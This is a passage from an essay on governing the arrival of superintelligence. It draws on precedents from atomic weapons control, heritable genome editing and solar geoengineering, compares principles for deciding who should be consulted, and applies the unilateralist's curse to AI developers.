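Some disputes can wait only if everyone agrees not to do anything irreversible in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree to ban sending probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, either for a limited time or unless there is widespread approval. Nobody would have to decide yet who owns other stars, and people could use superintelligence to think about how to govern them.

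This kind of agreement should be easier to reach than one dividing up the stars, because each country keeps its claims. Little would be lost by waiting, since most stars will still be there after a delay of decades. But the agreement could be hard to enforce. A country gains little from a legal claim to an asteroid if other countries refuse to recognise it, but it could send a probe to another star without their recognition. Governments would have to monitor launches, and a country might still cheat if it thought the first probes could secure a large part of the galaxy.

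The rule for ending the postponement is just as important. The strongest country can wait out a fixed end date, while a rule that requires everyone's consent lets any one country prolong the postponement forever. If ten countries each have an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing to end it, all ten will agree only about 35 percent of the time, but at least eight will agree about 93 percent of the time. Requiring eight votes would therefore make deadlock much less likely, though small countries might fear that the other eight would divide the stars without them.

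Governments could also promise to act when a specified event occurs. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a trigger point, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers, to mark the start of very rapid progress. Without one, each advance might look too small to justify a response. Countries could agree today that passing this point would open negotiations on space or suspend new claims there. But someone would have to determine when AI had reached it, and the companies with the best data might not want to report that it had.

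### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a much longer postponement, which they call the long reflection. Under the plan in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then take its time working out what future would be best, and only then try to bring it about.

MacAskill described the idea in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is 0.001 percent of that time, equivalent to about seven hours in an 80-year life. He wanted so much thought because people rarely notice the moral errors of their own time. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery even though he was brilliant and morally serious.

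MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient superintelligence to find out what was right and then do it. He wanted people to make the moral judgements themselves, or to hand them over only gradually, though AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences.

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the whole idea of a long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). In passages included in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices in the same direction often add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks that much control would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as proper. If ending the reflection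 required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever, so the plan might cause the lock-in it was meant to avoid.

Some who replied accepted much of this. One critic of Hanson called the long reflection "rather dystopian" but preferred even a permanent one to extinction, or to a future in which economic pressure had changed human values beyond recognition. The critic added that societies changed very slowly for most of history, so people may be better suited to a static world than Hanson thinks. Another reply attributed the dispute to different values, because Hanson doesn't seem to mind the future in his book *The Age of Em*, where copies of human minds run on computers. A participant who appears to be Hanson answered that such a world would contain a great deal of value, probably more than today's. The participant preferred that world, even without constraints, to an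 eternal reflection, and doubted that a long reflection would lead to better constraints.

Hanson's objection is much weaker against limited postponements. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider important decisions. An agreement on space probes would be one such case, since ordinary life on Earth could keep changing.

Another objection is that humanity may have to make irreversible choices to become safe. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, which is a choice people would want to reflect on first. Keeping the peace for 10,000 years would also mean asking some 500 generations to give up benefits for their distant descendants. Anyone who expected a rival to break the pause would have a reason to break it first. The debate also might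 not produce an answer, since two thousand years have not been enough to reconcile classical and Christian ideals.

MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he recommends "viatopia", an intermediate state in which society is on course for a very good future but hasn't chosen one yet. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but gets a good education. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, and with superintelligence the reflection might not take much calendar time.

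Stocker had considered something similar. By that essay's estimate, all the humans who have ever lived have carried out about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a planet-sized computer could do 10⁴² in a second, so it could repeat the whole history of human thought in a millionth of a second. A very short reflection would answer much of Hanson's objection, because nobody would have to keep society static for centuries. But people could not follow arguments at that speed, so they would have to let the machine judge or accept a slower process. They would also have to decide who controlled the computer before it could advise them.

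Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, sees a problem with leaving moral questions to later generations. If careful, altruistic people are in control by then, they will already have avoided most of the worst futures. The greater danger is that such people never gain control, and then nobody will take up the questions left to them. Gloor, who is especially concerned with preventing suffering, agrees that later generations will know more, but their knowledge will help only if they are still free to act on it.

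## Did political agreement come first with earlier technologies?

The American government built the atomic bomb, used it, and only then opened serious talks about controlling it. Geneticists tried to get agreement first. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that nobody should edit the genes of future children without broad agreement in society, but a Chinese researcher did so within three years. With solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, people disagree about whether even small experiments should wait for political agreement. In all three cases the outcome depended heavily on whether the people asking for delay could impose it.

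### Talks before the bomb was finished

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged the American and British governments to approach the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, about controlling the atomic bomb before they had finished building it. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of his memorandum to President Roosevelt, in which he warned that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

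Bohr wanted talks to run alongside the project and did not ask anyone to stop work. He thought the first talks could be hypothetical. Since the basic physics was public, governments could ask each other what they would do if someone released atomic energy on a large scale. A real agreement would require much more, including international supervision of every major industrial and military enterprise. He expected no country to accept that without a guarantee of its security.

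Bohr also wanted the offer made early, because while the bomb was unfinished it could be taken as friendly advice. If the leading country waited until its preparations were far advanced, the same offer might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. This resembles the case for bargaining behind a veil of ignorance, though Bohr worried more about trust than about who would win.

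Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. Their note of 19 September 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected telling the world about the bomb to seek an agreement, which was not quite what Bohr had proposed. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that he was not leaking information to the Russians. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt when they met, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he mainly came across as a possible security risk. The leak came instead from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who was spying for the Soviet Union.

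### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, completed a secret report for the government. Their main reason for hurrying had been fear of a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered a month earlier. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before United Nations representatives. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries helped to supervise it. If Japan kept fighting, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

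They had a second argument for readers who thought agreement was hopeless. If there had to be an arms race, America should want it to start as late as possible. Other governments would be reluctant to spend heavily on a weapon they could only guess at, while the United States built up its stock. This argument is hard to reconcile with the first, because a public demonstration that produced no treaty would have started the race anyway.

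The Franck Report's forecasts were good. It predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It also argued that America was unlikely to corner the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and probably had some. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the technology to exploit its poor ores quickly.

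Five days after the Franck Report, four senior physicists advised the government to use the bomb. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", partly because they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. At Potsdam that July, President Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, eight weeks after Franck and his colleagues had asked for a delay.

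The Chicago scientists had no way to make anyone wait, but Truman did, because no other country was close to having a bomb. However, people were still dying in the war with Japan, and if the bomb would end it sooner, more people would die during a delay for diplomacy.

### Inspection first or a ban first?

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission with twelve member countries. Two months later, a group of American advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The authority would spread those plants among countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

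Bernard Baruch, a financier, turned this into the official American proposal and presented it on 14 June. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after a system of control was working and penalties were in force. He said that a country about to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". He also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

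Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. A cable that day from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported that he also wanted two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific and industrial information and the other to work on policing and sanctions. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that he would consider measures to enforce the ban only once it was in place.

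| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's counterproposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | A new authority surveys uranium supplies, including the Soviet Union's | Countries ban atomic weapons |
| When America gives up its bombs | After the control system works | Within three months |
| Punishment of violators | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| If the process collapsed after the first step | America would have its bombs and know where Soviet uranium was | America would have no bombs, and nobody would have inspected the Soviet Union |

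The last row shows why neither side could accept the other's order. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's sequence as a hidden American veto, since the United States could walk away after the first stage having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's order was just as lopsided, because American troops were leaving Europe and the government relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army. Neither side could prove that it would take the later steps, which is an example of the commitment problem.

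In public, though, Baruch fought hardest over the veto. Critics including the commentator Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious remedy would be war, which a Security Council veto could not prevent.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) called this "a historic agreement" in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, published in the New York Herald Tribune. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and it failed within weeks.

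### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary. One was a conflict between transparency and security, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. The American government was also in no hurry. Officials joked that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase, and one war plan assumed that America would probably keep its atomic monopoly until 1956.

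In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet atomic bomb. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had criticised the Soviet position for omitting it. That concession may have been mostly for show. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

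Better diplomacy, therefore, probably wouldn't have been enough. The alternatives Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine are drastic, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, or the two countries having equal nuclear and conventional forces. Equality might have helped because rivals in an even race have the widest range of deals to choose from, but in 1946 only the United States had the bomb.

None of this quite tests Bohr's proposal, because he wanted talks in 1944, before Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb program. Approaching Stalin earlier would have had little downside, but Bohr's scheme required more inspection than Baruch's, and Stalin firmly opposed foreign inspectors. I doubt that starting two years earlier would have produced a treaty.

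When agreement failed, some people wanted to use America's monopoly on the atomic bomb while it lasted. Bertrand Russell, who in 1924 had put his hopes in a single dominant power, now called on the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war. One listener remembered him arguing for a nuclear attack before the Soviets had a bomb. American leaders held back partly because the public was tired of war and partly because they thought they had plenty of time.

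### What later treaties achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union never reached a general settlement, and their combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. They did eventually agree on narrower points. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and those with them promised to work towards disarmament. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited some American and Soviet weapons. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, presents SALT as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate, but concedes that the agreements did little to shrink existing arsenals.

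The large reductions came later. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and most of the decline in the 1990s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives a total of about 12,187 for January 2026, which is 83 percent below the peak. So the rivals agreed on limits during their conflict but made their deepest cuts after it had eased.

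Those gains are not secure. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, a review conference for the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Kristensen and colleagues find that the number of usable warheads is rising again.

For AI, the quarrel of 1946 is most useful as a warning about the order of concessions. If the United States asked China to declare all its data centres while American companies kept training new models, it would repeat Baruch's first step. The short joint suspension Bostrom suggests avoids this, because both countries would stop and admit inspectors at the same time.

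AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, many of which make agreement on AI look harder. One government controlled the American bomb project and was about four years ahead, whereas several companies are developing frontier AI with leads of perhaps a few months. Uranium is easier to track than software. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are much less valuable once a country has enough to retaliate after an attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Some differences favour agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests.

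### Genome editing and "broad societal consensus"

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) reports the organisers' conclusion that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

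The organisers wanted laboratory research to continue, even on embryos, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The condition therefore applied to deployment, and scientists could develop the technique while society decided whether to allow its use. One reason for consulting society was that edited genes would spread through later generations and across borders, and would be very hard to remove.

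But the organisers did not explain what would count as consensus, how to measure it, or whether one country's agreement was enough. They acknowledged that each nation had the final authority over its own laws. Ten of the twelve organisers were scientists or doctors, and the group did not put the matter to ordinary people, as the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had done with recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. They asked the academies to create a permanent forum that would include patients, people with disabilities and faith leaders. The Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of heritable editing, called the summit's conclusion "inconclusive" in *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*.

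In November 2018, just before the second international summit on human genome editing in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the work for its inadequate medical reason, bad study design, poor protection of the people involved and lack of transparency, but did not mention the absence of consensus on such editing.

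Their criteria for the future had also changed. They now asked for independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and "attention to societal effects". They expected public acceptance to vary from country to country, thought it was time to define a path towards clinical trials, and still called for an international forum. Attention to societal effects was a much weaker demand than consensus, because a government could consider those effects and still approve a use that most of its citizens opposed.

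A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Many other countries also prohibit the practice. At a third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers again called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025 several professional societies for cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year international moratorium. Yet by the end of that year American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of them, Preventive, had raised $30 million and that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI.

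As far as anyone knows, most scientists have waited, although society has never reached the consensus that the first summit called for. Laws, the risk of professional disgrace and weak demand probably did more to hold them back than the summit's call did. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can already have their embryos screened, so there has been little money in editing them. AI developers, by contrast, have paying customers and investors who expect growth.

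In another respect, AI should be easier to control. Many laboratories could edit an embryo, and He Jiankui's colleagues abroad could not stop him. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and they need enormous data centres to do it. But breaking a moratorium on AI could matter far more. He Jiankui's experiment harmed the reputation of Chinese science and gave China no advantage, while an AI company that kept training might gain a lead that its rivals could not close.

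### Solar geoengineering and the case against research

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international agreement not to use it. Any country that cooled the planet would change the climate for every other country, and some might lose rainfall while others gained. They argue that fair control would therefore have to give poorer and more vulnerable countries a real say. They think today's international institutions cannot provide this, and they see no prospect of institutions that could. They also fear that the promise of a cheap way to cool the Earth would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

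Biermann and colleagues therefore want governments to refuse the technology rather than wait for a settlement. Governments would withhold public money for its development, ban outdoor experiments, deny patents and reject deployment. General climate research could continue.

More than 60 scientists took the other side in a 2023 open letter that supported research on solar geoengineering without endorsing its use. They argued that as warming gets worse, governments may come under pressure to try it and will need to know what it would do. Research might also reveal good reasons never to use it. On this view, avoiding research wouldn't protect anyone, because a desperate government could go ahead anyway.

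Part of the disagreement is about whether research leads to deployment. Opponents expect each grant to create companies, careers and expectations that push towards deployment, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. But if countries cannot cooperate well enough to govern geoengineering, it is not obvious how they would enforce the ban that opponents want. One answer is that a ban requires less cooperation, because each government can withhold money and permits on its own, without agreeing with others on the right temperature for the Earth. A determined country could still go ahead, even if more cautious countries stayed out.

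A small Harvard University experiment, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), became the test case. It would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measured how the particles behaved. The researchers planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for summer 2021, which would have tested the equipment without releasing any material.

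In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in four countries, objected together with Swedish environmental groups. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or other people in Sweden, and they opposed the technology as well as the flight. The Saami Council had no legal veto, but an independent advisory committee set up by Harvard recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. The experiment never flew, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that it was over.

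Research continued elsewhere after SCoPEx ended. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. That October Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up that had kept the composition of its particles confidential, raised $60 million to develop particles and equipment that it hopes to sell to governments. Nobody can show that the end of SCoPEx caused either investment, but it didn't stop the field. The objectors had much more influence over a university team that had volunteered for outside scrutiny than over a privately funded company.

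The same could happen with AI. A developer that lets an outside panel delay its training runs may stop when the panel objects, while a less scrupulous rival carries on. The developer would also have far more to lose than SCoPEx, which had no customers. AI is also easier to develop in secret. A full programme to cool the planet would need fleets of aircraft flying for years, so other countries would notice and have time to respond. A company can train a powerful model inside a building and use it there before outsiders know what it can do.

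### Where restraint was cheap

The table compares the three technologies with frontier AI on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Embryo editing | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could go ahead | One government-run project | Many laboratories and clinics | Several states, perhaps with a company's help | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
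| How easy it is to hide | Easy from the public, harder from spies | Easy until a child is born | Easy for small tests, hard for full use | Hard to hide the data centre, easier to hide what the model can do |
| Money to be made | Unclear at the time | Little so far | Little unless governments buy it | A great deal |
| Gain from going first | Very large | Small | Uncertain | Possibly very large |

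People waited longest when they had little to gain by going ahead. Embryo editing offered small profits and no military advantage, so a vague condition and differing national laws were enough to hold most scientists back. The atomic bomb offered a huge wartime advantage, and neither Bohr nor Franck could offer Roosevelt or Truman anything comparable in exchange for delay.

Frontier AI resembles the bomb in this respect and also has commercial value, so a declaration like the one of 2015 would probably restrain very few developers. The main advantage is that few actors develop it. Governments could monitor a few dozen large data centres far more easily than every fertility clinic, and the United States and China could start by monitoring those data centres without settling their other disputes.

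## Who has a claim to be consulted?

The United States and China could agree to monitor each other's data centres without asking anyone else, although almost four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries. Expert appeals for action on AI can leave out even more people. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions to steer AI to society's benefit. Two days later, the statement had almost 2,000 signatures, according to *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (Axios, 2026).

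In Noema, Landemore asked who "we" were. The statement mentions society only once, as a beneficiary, and gives the public no role. This criticism is a little harsh, since the statement is only four sentences long and policymakers in a democracy do answer to voters. But voters in Kenya have no such hold over American policymakers, and technology leaders don't answer to voters at all.

### Everyone whose interests are affected

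Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition that people without a say are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

The principle risks being circular, because who is affected by a decision depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any possible decision would probably affect. He first defended this view in 2007. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates it and concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything.

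He thinks including unaffected people does no harm because they would vote at random and make no difference, but random votes can change a close result. Suppose a proposal affects a million people, who favour it by 510,000 to 490,000. If a billion unaffected people also voted by tossing a coin, it would fail about 26 percent of the time. This hardly matters for superintelligence, since almost everyone has an interest in the outcome, including people who have never used a chatbot.

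A rival view, which Goodin calls communitarian, takes existing political communities as given. On this view, if American voters alone approved superintelligence, people elsewhere would have no democratic complaint. Goodin objects that nobody could then have demanded votes for women or Aboriginal Australians in the name of democracy. In their introduction to a book on the all-affected principle, Fung and Gray describe the people this view leaves out, who are profoundly affected by a state's decisions but have no way to influence them through its democracy.

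Goodin would have guardians represent children. Parents already do this informally, and some theorists would give them extra votes, though he suspects grandparents would be more impartial. Guardianship doesn't work for distant generations. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, someone alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin gives 256, which is the figure for the eighth.) Few people could feel a parent's responsibility for any of them. Goodin would instead limit what present majorities may do, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future who could complain when a government neglected its duties.

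He also argues that each generation must stay free to make its own laws, and compares this to Mill's argument that people shouldn't be able to sell themselves into slavery. If he is right, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not legitimately create an AI government that later generations could never change.

Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that distant generations pose no problem because people today cannot affect them. A common argument for such a view is that today's choices change who will be born, so nobody born later would have been better off if people had chosen differently. By that reasoning, though, people born into a permanent tyranny would have no claim against those who set it up, which is hard to accept.

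### Those who must obey and those with most to lose

A narrower principle gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting rules. An American law on AI training runs would bind developers in the United States, so the village girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagined would have no claim to be consulted. If a superintelligence later enforced rules everywhere, she would gain a claim, but too late to influence whether anyone built it. The principle therefore works badly for a decision that might create a new ruler.

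In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes. A stake is the difference a decision makes to how well someone's life goes, so strong feelings are not enough. Suppose 100 people vote on a plan that makes 70 of them better off by 1 unit each and 30 worse off by 5 units each. The plan passes by 70 to 30 under majority rule, but fails by 150 to 70 if votes are weighted by stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, if everyone votes for their own interests, weighting votes this way always selects the option with the greater total benefit. The weights can also give priority to the worst-off.

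The weight given to each person has to depend on which two options are being compared. A patient with five years to live might have a great deal at stake in a choice between launching superintelligence next year and in 20 years, but almost nothing in a choice between 30 years and 40.

Since a disaster could kill anyone, this principle comes fairly close to one vote per person worldwide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour some kind of world government, because many decisions now have worldwide consequences. They also apply the principle to private organisations, so owning the computers wouldn't exempt a company. Dissatisfied customers can sometimes influence a company by leaving it, but someone who stops using ChatGPT could still die in a disaster caused by a later model.

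Brighouse and Fleurbaey would make the whole electorate the trustee for future people and for children's long-term political interests. This is risky when the decision is about superintelligence. In Bostrom's calculation, people alive now can gain centuries of life by accepting a risk of extinction. Future people would gain much less from an early launch, and would never exist if it killed everyone.

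It would also be hard to measure everyone's stakes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca that might avoid this. Everyone would receive the same total voting power and divide it among decisions. Someone terrified of superintelligence could use all of theirs in a vote on whether to build it. But someone with a lot at stake in many decisions would get no more power overall than someone with little at stake in any.

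### People who bear the risk

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a presumption that nobody may expose other people to risk, and asks what could override it. Standard risk analysis only compares total benefits with total risks. Hansson's counterexample is a gas leak in a factory. If the managers send in the only available repairman, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If they release the gas, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average and releasing the gas would cause ten, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to treat one man so unfairly.

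Hansson holds that people may impose a risk on someone if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but all of them get to drive. Hansson judges whole systems because a rule that every risk must benefit the person who bears it would ban most car traffic.

By this standard, a developer of superintelligence would have to show that people in poor countries would receive a fair share of the gains, however large the total. Hansson's rule therefore requires some settlement of disputes over distribution before anyone imposes the risk. The rule alone entitles people to fair treatment but does not give them a vote.

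*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites prominent researchers who argue that nobody may build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. If each of eight billion people had a veto and only one in a million used it, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Even a 50 percent chance of unanimity would require each person's chance of refusing to be about one in 11.5 billion.

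Hansson expects such vetoes to produce a "society of stalemates", in which one person stops another from driving and the other stops the first from burning coal. With superintelligence, frightened people could veto the launch while people with fatal diseases vetoed the delay. A supporter of the veto can answer that developers impose the danger, whereas nobody imposes the disease. That difference is real, but relying on it would let one person block a launch that everyone else wanted. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson argues more generally that attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to groups affected by engineering, planning or business have failed.

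### People who know most

AI researchers understand the technology better than most voters do, and John Stuart Mill would have given educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his proposal because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. They want experts to have more influence only by persuading others, who then cast their own votes. They are more open to giving experts extra weight when people have the same interests and differ only in what they know. Whether a safety test would detect a deceptive model is close to that kind of question, but people's interests differ on whether to accept a 5 percent risk of extinction for a chance of much longer lives.

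Experts can also be wrong about technical matters. Hansson points out that the possibility of expert error may be the largest part of the risk for non-experts. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone a right to rule. If it did, a superintelligence would soon have a stronger claim than any of its designers.

The table shows what each principle implies for a decision to build superintelligence.

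| Who should have a say | Other countries | Non-users | Children | Future people | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone affected | Equal votes | Equal votes | Through guardians | Through limits on majorities | Equal votes |
| Those who must obey | Only if the rules reach them | Only if the rules reach them | Perhaps, through guardians | Only if the rules last | Yes, if the rules cover their work |
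| Everyone, in proportion to stake | Votes by stake | Votes by stake | Through trustees | Through the electorate | Votes by stake, more influence in debate |
| Those put at risk | Fair treatment, or a veto if consent is required | The same | The same, with someone to act for them | Fair treatment, but they can't consent | The same as everyone else |
| Those who know most | Experts only | Experts only | No | No | Yes |

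### Informing, consulting and deciding

People can be consulted without gaining any power over the decision. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve citizens. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, citizens can hear and speak but officials keep the right to decide, which Arnstein calls tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

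Arnstein had advised the American government on participation, and her examples come from its programmes for poor neighbourhoods. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked a large meeting to vote on each part of a plan that residents had not helped to write. One observer compared the show of hands on a health clinic to asking who favours motherhood.

Surveys in some places found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them didn't know that free health insurance might have been an option. Similarly, a company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave may have already decided, without asking anyone, to build a far more powerful successor.

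Consultation can still improve a decision. Local shops in Denver overcharged some residents, and planners thought these residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops gave them credit and cashed their cheques, so they and the planners agreed to set up new credit institutions instead. But the residents could not have forced the planners to listen.

OpenAI's promise of "public consultation" is on the fourth of the eight rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, while an assembly with authority to set the pace of AI would be on the seventh. Different people may also have claims to different levels of participation. Anyone superintelligence could kill has a good claim to share in the decision, but a researcher's special knowledge supports only a claim to be heard, which consultation can satisfy.

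People can also have a say after release. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system for collecting reports of harm from AI already in use. Users' "loved ones" could also be entitled to report, including some who don't use the AI themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after users began to complain that it endorsed conspiracy theories, among other things. Such reports can lead a company to correct a bad product, but they would come too late if the harm were irreversible.

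### When one developer is enough

A project will almost never go ahead if everyone has a veto, but it probably will if anyone can start it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that too many projects go ahead when any one person can start them, even if everyone involved wants what is best for the world. This is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers independently consider a harmful launch, and each has a 90 percent chance of rightly holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead.

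In the general model, a project has a true value V, and each of N people estimates that value with a random error. If V is negative, the chance that a given person recognises the harm is F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that someone goes ahead anyway is

1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person judges correctly 84 percent of the time. But at least one person will go ahead about half the time in a group of four, and about 82 percent of the time in a group of ten.

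People can reduce the problem without talking to one another if anyone about to act alone first considers what it means that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, they should do so whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above 0, but if four people can act, each should require an estimate above 1.

The developers could also vote. The table covers ten developers, each assumed to judge correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the launch is harmful or beneficial.

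| Rule | Chance that a harmful launch goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial launch goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one developer can launch | 65% | Almost 100% |
| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | One in ten billion | 35% |

Requiring six votes avoids nearly all the mistakes in both directions, but only because the developers' errors are independent. Real developers use similar methods and read the same research, so they may all be wrong together. A vote among developers also gives no say to anyone else who would bear the risk.

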